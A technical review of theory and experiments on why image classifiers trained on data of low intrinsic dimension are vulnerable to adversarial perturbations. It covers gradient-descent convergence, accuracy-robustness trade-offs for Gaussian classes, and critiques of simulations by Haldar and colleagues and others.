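The theory covers logistic regression and a two-layer linear network whose layers are trained in turn, with labels of +1 or −1. In the on-manifold directions, the data has standard deviation σ_on. Most points lie on their class's side of zero, and a share ν lies on the other side. In the off-manifold directions, each class has its own mean and uniform noise with a much smaller standard deviation, σ_off.

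The loss curves upward in each direction roughly in proportion to the variance there. Gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, and a step much larger than 1/σ_on² would overshoot along the steep on-manifold ones. With that step size, each step removes only a fraction of about (σ_off/σ_on)² of the remaining error in the off-manifold weights. To bring the weights within δ of their best values, the theorem gives these numbers of steps, up to constants:

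on-manifold: ln(1/δ); off-manifold: (σ_on/σ_off)² ln(1/δ).

If σ_off is a hundredth of σ_on, the off-manifold weights need 10,000 times as many steps.

A companion theorem explains why the delay is easy to miss. Training only the on-manifold weights quickly reduces the loss to order ν ln 2, where ν is the fraction of points on the wrong side. Reducing it further depends on the slow off-manifold directions. If ν is 1%, the loss at this stage is about 0.007, so training looks finished while most of the off-manifold learning remains. If ν = 0, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero without the slow phase.

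The proof treats the size of the data's mean relative to σ_off as a constant, so its rate needs careful interpretation. The learning time depends on the gap between the classes as well as on the noise around each mean. In the example with u and s, training learns the second feature because its value of ±0.5 produces a gradient. The rate would suggest an infinite learning time for this feature, since it has no variance within a class. Learning stops completely in a direction only if the inputs are exactly zero there, as in the proof by Melamed and colleagues.

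The theorems also concern linear models, which become more l2 robust as they converge further. A ReLU network trained on many clusters per class can be fragile even at the limit it converges to, and slow convergence cannot explain that fragility.

### Long training and second-order methods on images

In theory, Newton's method avoids the delay. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which gives small steps in steep directions and large steps in flat ones, so the rate no longer depends on σ_on/σ_off. That matrix is too large to invert for most networks, so Haldar and colleagues used KFAC, which approximates the curvature one layer at a time with products of smaller matrices.

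They trained convolutional networks without adversarial examples for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Some networks used Adam, a common first-order method, and others used Adam combined with KFAC. The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but robust accuracy kept rising for the rest of training, and rose much faster with KFAC. At an l-infinity attack size of 0.3, the KFAC networks reached about 80% robust accuracy on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. Mądry and colleagues reported 3.5% for a normally trained MNIST network at that size. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of Adam gave about 60% at 8/255, more than the 47% that Haldar and colleagues quote for adversarial training.

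These numbers are unusually high for standard training, and the choice of attack could have inflated them. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as the network's outputs grow. Once the raw output for the correct class exceeds the others by about 100, the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and PGD stops changing the input. Long training keeps raising the outputs, so measured robustness could improve even if the decision boundary didn't move. An attack on the differences between raw outputs would be a stronger test because it avoids this problem.

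The gains also disappeared in networks with batch normalization, which rescales the units' responses using averages over a batch of inputs. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to these networks' implicit bias, which is towards equal margins for all training points instead of the largest possible margin.

It is also uncertain whether KFAC helps because it corrects for curvature. *Gradient Descent on Neurons* (2022) reports that KFAC performs significantly better than exact second-order updates and is not closely related to them. Its evidence suggests that KFAC approximates a first-order method applied to the units' responses instead of the weights. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods* (2025) likewise calls it unclear whether true second-order methods are better than the approximations meant to imitate them. The faster gains with KFAC therefore fit the theory of slow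 directions but do not confirm it.

### Dimension reduction and adversarial training

Haldar and colleagues begin their 2026 paper by observing that dimension reduction has not made classifiers as robust as we would expect if unused dimensions cause fragility. They explain that the usual methods discard directions of low variance, which may contain the features that separate overlapping classes. In the example with u and s, the best classifier without s misclassifies 10% of the points, and many of the other points lie close to the boundary.

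If the data really lie in a linear subspace, projecting each input onto it before classification would remove every perturbation that relies on what remains of the initial weights. With cluster shifts, projecting onto the signal subspace would remove the off-manifold attack but not the on-manifold attack, which is the shorter of the two in the ten-cluster example. Disappointing results from dimension reduction are therefore also compatible with the 2024 theory.

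The two papers also explain the success of adversarial training differently, and neither proves its explanation. In the 2024 account, the perturbed training points fill a small ball around every original point, so the training data have the full ambient dimension and the gap disappears. In the 2026 account, the perturbations increase the variance in the off-manifold directions, which speeds up learning there. Raising σ_off from a hundredth to a tenth of σ_on would cut the extra training time from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. On this view, standard training would eventually find the same kind of robust classifier, whereas in the 2024 theory more time does not help because the network is fragile at convergence.

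## Proofs about the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in low-dimensional data

In the theorems so far, a robust classifier usually exists because the classes are well separated, and training either finds it or doesn't. When classes overlap, even the best classifier makes mistakes, and the most accurate classifier may not be the most robust. Other proofs derive the best possible classifier for overlapping Gaussian classes, regardless of the training method.

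### Two overlapping Gaussian classes

Suppose that the label y is +1 with probability π and −1 otherwise, and that the input x comes from N(yμ, I_D). A linear classifier predicts +1 when w·x exceeds a threshold c, where w has length 1. Its two error rates are

standard error = π Φ(c − w·μ) + (1 − π) Φ(−c − w·μ),

robust error = π Φ(c + ε − w·μ) + (1 − π) Φ(−c + ε − w·μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. An l2 attacker moves each point a distance ε straight towards the boundary, which has the same effect as reducing w·μ by ε.

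Both errors are smallest when w points along μ, so only the threshold is left to choose. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, show that the best threshold is q/(2|μ|) for the standard error and q/(2(|μ| − ε)) for the robust error, where q = ln((1 − π)/π) and ε is less than |μ|. They also prove that no classifier, including a deep network, has a lower robust error than the best linear one. A half-space gains less probability than any other region of equal Gaussian probability when both expand by ε in every direction, so for any classifier there is a linear one whose standard and robust errors are no higher.

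Their illustration uses |μ| = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, for which the formulas give these errors:

| Classifier | Threshold | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest standard error | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Lowest robust error | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always predicts −1 | none | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Under attack, the most accurate classifier does slightly worse than one that ignores its input. The robust classifier protects the larger class by making more errors on the smaller one. It mislabels 65% of the unperturbed points labeled +1, compared with 38% for the most accurate classifier.

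If the classes are equally common, q and both thresholds are zero, so the same classifier minimizes both standard and robust error. Its robust error is still much higher than its standard error, at 30.9% compared with 15.9%. "Trade-off" can therefore mean a conflict between two goals or a gap between two error rates, and only the gap occurs when the classes are balanced.

Under l-infinity attacks, accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are balanced. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best robust linear classifier shrinks each coordinate of μ toward zero by ε and sets any coordinate smaller than ε in magnitude to zero. Suppose that μ has one coordinate of 1 and a hundred coordinates of 0.1. The most accurate classifier uses all of them and has a standard error of 7.9%, but an l-infinity attack of size 0.2 raises its error to 56%. The best robust linear classifier uses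 only the large coordinate, with a standard error of 15.9% and a robust error of 21.2%.

These formulas do not extend easily to many clusters. With three classes whose means lie on a line, the best thresholds can jump after a tiny change in the class frequencies, because the classifier stops predicting the middle class. For means at the corners of a triangle or another regular polygon, Dobriban and colleagues offer only conjectures.

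### Classifiers that use only the signal

The l2 formulas depend on the length of μ but not on D, so unused dimensions do not by themselves make the best classifier less robust. Dobriban and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Suppose the data occupy the first d coordinates and are zero in the other g. For any classifier f, let f* be the classifier that sets the last g coordinates of its input to zero and then applies f. The robust error of f* is no higher than that of f.

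The two classifiers agree on all unperturbed data. A perturbation fools f* only if its on-manifold part alone fools f. This part is no larger than the whole perturbation, so f is also vulnerable at that attack size. The proof does not need Gaussian data. The lemma is stated for every norm, but the proof requires that setting coordinates to zero never makes a perturbation larger, which is true for all l_p norms.

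The result carries over to any linear subspace for l2 attacks, because orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector, but it does not carry over for l-infinity attacks. For example, suppose the data are the points (2t, t) on a line in a plane, with the sign of t as the label. Projecting an input onto the line estimates t as (2x₁ + x₂)/5, which an l-infinity perturbation of size ε can change by up to 0.6ε. Estimating t as x₁/2 instead reduces the maximum change to 0.5ε. The weights of this second classifier have a component orthogonal to the line, and here that off-manifold component makes the classifier more robust.

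### The latent model of Javanmard and Mehrabi

Javanmard and Mehrabi prove their results for the latent model described earlier, in which x = φ(Wz) and the hidden signal z comes from N(yμ, I_d). The slope of φ must be at least some constant c > 0 everywhere. In a second version, z comes from N(0, I_d) and the label is +1 with probability f(z·β), where β is a fixed vector and f is an increasing function such as the logistic function. In both versions, they study the gap between robust and standard error, which they call the boundary risk.

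Their main theorem concerns the most accurate classifier. For l_p attacks with p ≥ 2, its gap tends to zero as D grows if

ε_p D^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min(W) → 0,

where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any signal.

The proof is short for the Gaussian mixture with l2 attacks. The most accurate classifier first recovers z from x and then applies the best linear rule to z. If φ is the identity, a perturbation of length ε moves the recovered signal by at most ε/σ_min(W). For a general φ, undoing it can stretch the perturbation by a further factor of up to 1/c. In the direction of μ, each class has a normal distribution with variance 1, whose density never exceeds 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4. The share of points close enough to the boundary to cross it is therefore limited:

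gap ≤ ε / (c √(2π) σ_min(W)).

The extra factor of D in the theorem converts an l_p budget into the largest l2 length it allows.

In the worked example described earlier, φ is the identity and σ_min(W) is √(D/d), so for any fixed l2 attack size the gap shrinks to zero as D/d grows. With balanced classes, |μ| = 1 and ε = 1, the standard error is 15.9% for every D/d, while the robust error falls from 50% at D = d to 21.9% at D/d = 20 and 17.3% at D/d = 300.

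This improvement comes from the scale of W, which spreads the data out as D grows. With the orthonormal matrix M of the cluster model, σ_min is 1 and the robust error in this example stays at 50% for every D. For l-infinity attacks, the condition in the worked example reduces to ε√d → 0. D cancels because the l2 length that an l-infinity attacker can use grows as fast as the signal. A small intrinsic dimension therefore helps against a fixed change per pixel, but the theorem does not show that a large ambient dimension helps.

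Javanmard and Mehrabi also show that some classifiers stay fragile however large D/d becomes. Their example is a classifier that uses only the first coordinate of x. They calculate that the gap is at least Φ(ε/√2) − 1/2, which is 26% at ε = 1. The example is weak when d is large, because one coordinate then gives little information about the label and the classifier is close to guessing.

Simulations of the most accurate classifier used D = 300 and d between 1 and 300, with the entries of W drawn from N(0, 1/d) and results averaged over 100 random draws for each d. At ε = 1, the gap shrank towards zero as d fell. This agrees with the bound, which for a typical W limits the gap to about 18% at d = 30 and 4.4% at d = 3.

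For a test closer to real images, they fitted a mixture of ten nearly d-dimensional Gaussians to the MNIST zeros and another to the sixes, then generated new images from these mixtures. The best classifier for such images has an exact formula. They took one generated 6 for each of three values of d and increased the l2 attack size until the classifier failed. It failed at 22.6 for d = 1, 11 for d = 10 and 7 for d = 100. In another test, with 1,000 generated images and attacks of size 12, the gap fell to zero as d decreased.

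The trend matches the theory, but the attack sizes are hard to interpret. Javanmard and Mehrabi computed the perturbations on a separately trained neural network, so a direct attack on the exact classifier might succeed with smaller perturbations. A perturbation of 22.6 is also very large, since two MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most 28 apart.

### Why a robust classifier can exist and training can miss it

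These results seem to conflict with the proofs that networks trained on low-dimensional data are fragile. But a theorem about the best classifier does not say which classifier training selects. Another result of Javanmard and Mehrabi makes the difference concrete. For a linear classifier with weights θ, whose on-manifold part is θ_on, the condition for a vanishing gap (with φ the identity) becomes

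(ε_p D^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min(W)) · |θ| / |θ_on| → 0.

Off-manifold weights increase |θ| without affecting accuracy. In the worked example with D/d = 20, the best classifier has a robust error of 21.9%. Adding off-manifold weights until the squared length of θ is spread evenly over all D directions, as it is on average for random starting weights, raises |θ|/|θ_on| to √(D/d), which exactly cancels the benefit of the larger D. The standard error is still 15.9%, but the robust error returns to 50%.

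Adversarial training removes these weights. For a linear classifier and l2 attacks, it minimises the average of ℓ(y x·θ − ε|θ|), where ℓ is a decreasing loss. Any off-manifold component of θ increases |θ| without changing x·θ for any data point, so the minimiser has no such component. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the gap of the trained classifier then vanishes under the original condition on W, even though the training method uses no information about the subspace. In simulations with D = 100 and 300 training points, the gap also fell towards zero for three nonlinear choices of φ, including tanh, which flattens out and so violates the theory's condition on the slope. However, the theorem limits only the gap, which does not guarantee accuracy, since a classifier that always gives the same answer also has no gap.

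Standard training finds the robust solution in some models. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent from zero weights meets the same condition because its weights never leave the data subspace. The fragility proofs concern ReLU networks, whose weakness comes from random starting weights or from combining many clusters in each unit.

### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

Robust error counts every perturbation that produces a wrong prediction, even one that moves the input into a region where the other label is more likely. To separate out such cases, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) calls an attack consistent if it changes the prediction but not the true score, which determines the probability of each label. This condition is stricter than preserving the true label, so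 the paper's error rates are lower bounds on the error that label-preserving attacks can cause.

Under this definition, the most accurate classifier for the two-class Gaussian mixture has no weakness. It depends only on the true score, μ·x, so no consistent attack can change its prediction. For balanced classes, the entire rise from 15.9% to 30.9% comes from perturbations that change the true odds. By contrast, if the signal alone determines the label of low-dimensional data, every off-manifold perturbation that fools the classifier is consistent.

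Vilucchio and colleagues first study a linear classifier with learned weights ŵ when the true score is w*·x. A consistent perturbation has to be orthogonal to w*, so it can exploit only ŵ_⊥, the part of ŵ orthogonal to w*. An l2 attack of size ε exists at x exactly when

ε |ŵ_⊥| ≥ |ŵ·x|.

A consistent attack must be 1.15 times as long as an unrestricted one when the angle between ŵ and w* is 60 degrees, and 5.8 times as long when the angle is 10 degrees. With finitely many training points per dimension, even the best estimate of w* is imperfect under the paper's assumptions, so some consistent attacks always remain.

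For inputs from N(0, I_D/D), which have a length of about 1, the probability that a consistent attack exists is 2Φ(ε√D |ŵ_⊥|/|ŵ|) − 1. At 60 degrees and ε = 0.05, this is about a third for D = 100 and 95% for D = 2,000. The probability rises with D because the typical distance from an input to the boundary shrinks as 1/√D while the input's length stays the same.

Their second model has a latent signal z in d dimensions and inputs x = Fz + u, where F is a D-by-d matrix and u is noise of length about 1. The true score is w*·z. The attacker perturbs z instead of x, so the input changes only within the signal subspace. Off-manifold weights now make attacks less likely to succeed, the opposite of their earlier effect, but they don't make the classifier more accurate. They respond to the noise u, which tends to push scores away from zero, and the attacker cannot use them.

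For the exact calculations, F copies the signal into the first d features and leaves only noise in the rest. If D is less than d, F drops some signal coordinates. Vilucchio and colleagues report that a random Gaussian F gives the same behaviour, so the findings do not depend on the signal aligning with the coordinate axes.

With optimally tuned adversarial training, more training data reduced every measured error. Adding features lowered the consistent robust error over the plotted range of D/n, where n is the number of training points, but left the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error nearly constant or slightly higher. The consistent boundary error counts only points that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. The consistent robust error is the sum of this error and the standard error, so it fell because the extra features made the classifier more accurate,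 even though they made it no harder to attack. A two-layer ReLU network trained on the same kind of data showed the same trends.

They also derive a limit in which D/n tends to infinity, where the consistent robust error rises and the consistent boundary error falls. In their expansion, the correlation between the learned and true scores tends to zero, which would bring the standard error to 50%. But a much simpler classifier, whose weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, has a standard error of only about 29% when n = d and D is very large. The two results are hard to reconcile because strongly regularised logistic regression approaches this simpler classifier, so the predicted reversal needs an independent check.

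## Simulations with data of known dimension

In 2024, Haldar and colleagues compared how large an attack has to be inside and outside the known signal subspace of their cluster model.

### The 2024 simulation

Haldar and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 2,000 hidden units on 1,000 points from the recipe given earlier. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training points, for 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. They used Kaiming normal initialization, which draws each layer's starting weights independently from a normal distribution with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. Every network reached 100% training accuracy, and the results are averages over ten runs per setting.

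They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD, separately in the whole space, on the manifold and off it. For the on-manifold attack, they multiplied the gradient by the projection matrix P_on = M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, and for the off-manifold attack by I − P_on. Finding the smallest successful perturbation for every point would take too much computation, so they raised the attack size until robust accuracy on test points fell to 10%. This size, the attack threshold, is only an upper limit on the true value, as with any PGD measurement.

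The projection works for l2 attacks because each step is a multiple of the projected gradient. In an l-infinity attack, PGD takes the sign of each coordinate, and the resulting vector is generally outside the subspace. At d = 100 and D = 2,000, about a third of the squared length of a supposedly on-manifold step would lie off the manifold unless the experimenter projects again after taking the signs, which the paper doesn't mention.

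The paper does not state the number of clusters, which affects how to interpret the 10% level. With ten equal clusters, robust accuracy falls to 10% when attacks succeed on about nine of them, so one or two unusually robust clusters could determine the threshold. The paper plots the thresholds as curves without giving their values, so its findings are about trends.

### Raising the ambient dimension

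In the first experiment, d stayed at 100 while D grew. According to the paper's theorem, off-manifold attacks become easier as D grows and on-manifold attacks become slightly harder, until both level off. Haldar and colleagues report that the l2 thresholds followed these trends for both sizes of cluster shift. The on-manifold share of the unrestricted attack also shrank as D grew. They take this as a sign that the network becomes more vulnerable to off-manifold perturbations even when the attacker can use any direction.

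The theorem's formulas suggest how large these trends should be. With ten clusters and the larger shift, and with all omitted constants set to 1, the off-manifold l2 bound is 8.9 at D = 200, 6.5 at D = 2,000 and 6.4 at D = 10,000. The on-manifold bound rises from 4.0 to 4.5 over the same range. Nearly all of the change happens before D reaches 20 times d, so the simulation can confirm that a dimension gap matters, but not that l2 fragility keeps growing as the gap widens.

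The shrinking on-manifold share needs a baseline. A perturbation in a random direction has an average share of d/D, which falls from 50% at D = 200 to 5% at D = 2,000 and 1% at D = 10,000. The share would fall even if the attack directions were unrelated to the manifold. Dividing the observed share by d/D would show whether the attack's perturbations are more off-manifold than random ones.

In the l-infinity results, the measured on-manifold threshold fell towards zero, like the off-manifold one, which clearly differs from the theorem. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the random M, but an exactly orthonormal M with a random orientation would give the same result. A vector of length 6 in a randomly oriented subspace has an l-infinity size of about 0.5 at D = 2,000 and about 0.2 at D = 20,000, because its length spreads over more coordinates. If the signal instead occupied the first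 100 coordinates, every on-manifold vector of length 6 would have an l-infinity size of at least 0.6, whatever the value of D.

The measured result is compatible with the theorem's upper bounds, but not with their apparent implication that only off-manifold attacks become arbitrarily small in the l-infinity norm.

### Two explanations with the same trend

The first experiment cannot show whether off-manifold fragility comes from the cluster shifts, as in the theorem, or from leftover starting weights, as Melamed and colleagues propose. Both explanations predict that the off-manifold l2 threshold falls roughly in proportion to √(D/g) as D grows.

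Varying the size of the shift is a better test. Shrinking the shift from length √d to length 1 makes the theorem's off-manifold bound ten times larger at d = 100. The more exact calculation for ten clusters in an earlier section gives a fivefold increase, from 6.5 to 33. If the starting weights are responsible, the threshold should hardly change. Haldar and colleagues ran both sizes but do not compare their thresholds in the text. The text and the caption of their main figure also conflict about which row of plots belongs to which shift.

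A rough estimate suggests that the starting weights matter a great deal in this simulation. With ten clusters, five in each class, D = 2,000, the smaller shift and the logistic loss, the vector of starting weights has norm about 63. There are so many weights that a small change to each is enough to fit ten clusters, and the network stays nearly linear in its weights during training. Under this approximation, the output at the training points reaches about 7.5 after 1,000 steps, while the weight vector moves only about 2 from its starting point. The theorem instead describes the limit in which the starting weights have become negligible.

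At that stage, the starting weights contribute about 1.4 to the length of the off-manifold gradient, and the weights learned from the shifts contribute less than 0.1. With the larger shift, the learned weights contribute about 0.4. In both cases, the boundary would be five or six units away in an off-manifold direction, mainly because of the starting weights.

Much longer training would change this only slowly, since a thousand times as many steps would roughly double both the output and the distance to the boundary.

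*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their 2026 paper, gives a different reason to train for longer. They trained a network on two long, thin classes in a plane. Accuracy on training and test data was 100% from 100 epochs onwards. The boundary settled quickly when the classes did not overlap along the long axis, but when they did, it kept moving to a safer position long after epoch 100. The signal alone separates well-spaced clusters, so this mechanism should have little effect in the 2024 simulation.

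### Small starting weights and weight decay

Haldar and colleagues tested the role of the starting weights in two experiments. In one, they made these weights 100 times smaller. In the other, they used weight decay of 0.1 and, to save computing time, trained for 500 epochs instead of 1,000. At this setting, a weight that the data don't affect shrinks to less than 1% of its starting value after 500 steps. Repeating the main experiment with 500 epochs and no weight decay did not change its result.

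Both changes removed almost all of the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues blame for the vulnerability. The networks became slightly more robust, but Haldar and colleagues report that they remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks. This is the paper's best evidence that the cluster shifts are a cause.

The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the shift. With the larger shift, the estimates above predict that the threshold will change little, from between five and six to 6.5, because the learned weights take over as soon as the leftover weights are gone. With the smaller shift and ten clusters, the threshold should rise to about 33. If it stayed near its old value, neither explanation would account for that, at least with so few clusters. Haldar and colleagues do not discuss the two sizes separately.

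### The missing control

No run in the paper leaves out the cluster shifts. Without them and without ambient noise, any off-manifold fragility has to come from the starting weights. Anyone who rebuilds the simulation could add this control:

```
fix d = 100, D = 2,000, k = 10, five clusters per class
fix M, the cluster means and the noise ξ for all runs
for τ² in {0, 1/D, d/D}:
    for starting scale in {1, 0.01}:
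        train as in the original simulation
        record the off-manifold l2 threshold
```

The table gives rough predictions for the six runs. The middle column is based on the nearly linear approximation, and the last column is based on the assumption that the learned weights have reached their limiting direction.

| Cluster shift | Ordinary starting weights | Starting weights 100 times smaller |
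|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 6 | over 100 |
| Length 1 (τ² = 1/D) | 5 to 6 | about 33 |
| Length √d (τ² = d/D) | 5 to 6 | about 6.5 |

If the first row showed no off-manifold fragility with ordinary starting weights, the cluster shifts would be the only cause. If all three rows matched in the middle column but differed in the last, both mechanisms would be real, and the starting weights would have the larger effect under ordinary training.

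The experiments of Melamed and colleagues already cover part of the first row, since their data had no shifts. But they used different networks and data, so their thresholds are not comparable with those of Haldar and colleagues.

### Raising the intrinsic dimension

In a second experiment, D stayed at 2,000 while d varied, and networks became more robust as d grew. Haldar and colleagues say this is because a larger d means more on-manifold information. A larger d also means a smaller dimension gap, so the result seems to support their theory.

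However, the recipe also makes the signal stronger as d grows, because the cluster means have length √d. Going from d = 100 to d = 400 shrinks the gap by 16%, from 1,900 to 1,600, but doubles the distance between clusters. For ten clusters and the larger shift, the formula for the converged network predicts that the off-manifold threshold rises from 6.5 to 14.1, which is an increase of only 9% relative to the length of the means. Most of the extra robustness would therefore come from moving the clusters further apart. Dividing each threshold by √d, or giving the means the same length for every d, would isolate the effect of dimension.

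### Concentric spheres

Researchers have used data of known dimension to study adversarial examples since at least 2018. Gilmer and colleagues used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, which no linear classifier can separate. Their attack stays on a sphere by rescaling the point to its original length after every PGD step. On the inner sphere, the nearest error is only 0.18 away on average. The best boundary, halfway between the spheres, is 0.15 away, but reaching it means leaving the sphere, while these errors lie on it.

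When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in lower dimensions, the attack found no errors below 100 dimensions. Fragility therefore increased with intrinsic dimension here, whereas it decreased in the cluster simulation. The difference in scaling can explain this, since the spheres keep the same radii in every dimension while the cluster means grow as √d.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that applies to any classifier. If a share p of the inner sphere gets the right label, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

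Φ⁻¹(p) / √D,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The reason is geometric. The set of errors that stays furthest from a typical point is a cap at one pole, and in high dimensions almost all of the sphere lies close to the equator, so even a small cap has to come near it. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and their errors were about as far away as the bound allows.

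Separated clusters cannot show this effect, because networks trained on them make almost no errors on clean data. In the cluster theorems, fragility comes from the position of the boundary between the clusters, whereas on the spheres it follows from misclassifying a tiny share of the data.

One of the three designs makes the errors easy to count. It squares the hidden units' inputs instead of applying a ReLU, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes. The network classifies every point correctly if all the axis coefficients lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. It met this condition when trained on an unlimited supply of points. When it was trained on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside the range, yet its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure in the same paper gives 394 coefficients and 10⁻¹¹.) The effects of the coefficients that are too large and those that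 are too small cancel out on a typical point, but an attacker can choose a point where they don't.

Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. As with the clusters, a robust solution existed, but ordinary training moved the network away from it.

### CIRCLES and PLANES

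Khoury and Hadfield-Menell objected that Gilmer and colleagues had too few samples for spheres of 499 dimensions, so errors on the data manifold were to be expected. To show that adversarial examples exist even when a network classifies the whole manifold correctly, they used data of very low intrinsic dimension, which a modest sample can cover densely, and varied the number of extra dimensions in the surrounding space. Their CIRCLES dataset consists of two concentric circles, and their PLANES dataset consists of two parallel planes.

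A robust classifier for CIRCLES exists in any number of dimensions. If a point is at distance h from the plane of the circles and its projection onto that plane is at distance ρ from their centre, then it is at distance √((ρ − r)² + h²) from the circle of radius r. For radii 1 and 3, the distances to the two circles are equal when ρ = 2, whatever the value of h. The best boundary is therefore the cylinder ρ = 2, which is at distance 1 from both circles however many dimensions are added. The networks nevertheless became less robust as the codimension grew.

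Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that other algorithms are less sensitive to codimension. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, shows why this is possible. A perturbation of length h at right angles to the plane of the circles adds h² to the squared distance from every training point, so the nearest point and the label stay the same.

CIRCLES also comes close to the missing control. Both circles lie in one plane, so the data have no cluster shifts from which a network could learn off-plane weights. The natural explanation for any off-plane fragility is then weights left over from initialization, as in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues.

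PLANES bears on how much data adversarial training needs. Suppose the planes are 2 apart, the training points form a regular grid on each, and the classifier has to be robust to perturbations of size ε < 1. If we know only that training made the classifier correct within a ball around each training point, the balls can have a radius of at most 1, since larger ones from the two classes would overlap. Robustness at the middle of a grid cell is then guaranteed only if the nearest training point is at most √(1 − ε²) away. The nearest-neighbour rule is robust there at any distance below 2√(1 − ε), which is at least √2 times as large. For flat classes of dimension d, covering with balls therefore takes at least 2^(d/2) times as many points as the nearest-neighbour rule needs, a factor of 2 for planes and about 10¹⁵ for d = 100.

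In practice, a network trained on such balls may also be correct between them, but the calculation shows that correctness on the balls alone does not guarantee robustness with realistic amounts of data. This difficulty does not show up with separated clusters, because each cluster is so tight that a few samples represent it well.

### FONTS

The FONTS letters of Stutz and colleagues lie on a known, curved manifold, whereas the cluster model uses flat patches. The dataset has 960,000 training images and 40,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, made by rotating letters by up to 90 degrees in either direction, scaling them by factors between 0.75 and 1.15, and applying the other distortions mentioned earlier. This process is differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient with respect to the rotation or scale instead of the pixels.

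They studied 4,377 successful l-infinity perturbations of size up to 0.3 against convolutional networks and found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold at almost a right angle. They find this intuitive, since leaving the manifold should be the easiest way to fool a well-trained classifier.

A random direction would produce much the same angle. For a given letter and typeface, the manifold has only a few dimensions, one for each distortion parameter. Even with ten parameters, a random direction in the 784-dimensional pixel space would have only about 1.3% of its squared length along the manifold. The measurement therefore rules out a strong preference for directions along the manifold, but it does not show that attacks avoid them.

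Stutz and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 to separate robustness from ordinary generalisation. They concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation and improves with more data, while robustness to ordinary attacks does not depend on generalisation when the amount of training data varies. The 2024 cluster simulation could not test this, because its training sets all had 1,000 points. But in the theorems of Frei and colleagues, accurate networks are fragile inside the signal space. This implies that good generalisation does not ensure on-manifold robustness in the cluster model, unlike what Stutz and colleagues found for letters.

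## Experiments on image classifiers that test the models' predictions

The cluster model predicts that adding uninformative dimensions to a classifier's inputs makes it easier to fool. Researchers have added such dimensions to real images by surrounding them with a blank border or by raising their resolution. Only raising the resolution changes the distances between images, so the two kinds of experiment need different measures of robustness.

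### Grey borders

In their 2024 paper, Haldar and colleagues added a border of P grey pixels, with value 0.5, to every side of the MNIST digits. A border of three pixels enlarges the images from 28 by 28 to 34 by 34 and raises D from 784 to 1,156. In general, D grows by 4P² + 112P, not by 4P² + 2P as the paper states. Every image gets the same border, so the size of an l2 attack of a given length, relative to the data, doesn't depend on P.

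The experiments trained a small convolutional network 30 times for each border width, stopping either after 10 epochs or at a training loss of 0.02. As the border widened, the l2 attack size needed to reduce accuracy to a low level fell and then levelled off, as the paper's theory predicts. The networks also became less robust to l-infinity attacks. The l-infinity pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST, for which the paper gives no l2 result.

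With a three-pixel border, a fixed l-infinity budget allows 1.21 times as much l2 change as it does without one. All of the extra change is in the border, because the limit for each original pixel stays the same. A network that ignored the border would be exactly as robust as one trained without it. Both results therefore show that the networks respond to pixels that never varied during training.

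The levelling off fits the theorem, but the fall is probably larger than the theorem predicts. Both explanations of off-manifold fragility make the l2 threshold roughly proportional to √(D/g). With d = 38, the highest estimate for MNIST, this factor is 1.025 without a border and 1.017 with a three-pixel border. It can never drop below 1, so the predicted fall is at most 2.5%, however wide the border. Haldar and colleagues describe a fall that is visible in their plots, so something else probably contributes.

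One candidate is the colour of the border. If the attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, it can only brighten a digit's black background, but it can lighten or darken a grey pixel. Another is the size of the network, because its first fully connected layer has to grow with the image.

The border also cannot contain the cluster shifts on which the theorem depends, because it is identical in every image. The experiment therefore tests the general idea that unused dimensions cause fragility, not the specific mechanism that Haldar and colleagues proved. The result could come from starting weights left over after training, or from filters that the network learned on the digits and applied to the border. An attack confined to the border pixels would measure this fragility directly, but the paper reports none.

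### Photographs at three resolutions

For a test with larger images, Haldar and colleagues took the dog and church photographs from ImageNet, scaled them to 320 by 320 pixels, and made smaller copies at 128 and 64 pixels per side. They trained ResNet18 for 20 epochs at each resolution, again 30 times, and reached about 99% accuracy every time. They attacked the networks using l-infinity PGD with perturbations of up to 16/255. Networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable. Since their estimates of intrinsic dimension hardly changed with resolution, they attribute the greater vulnerability to the wider dimension gap.

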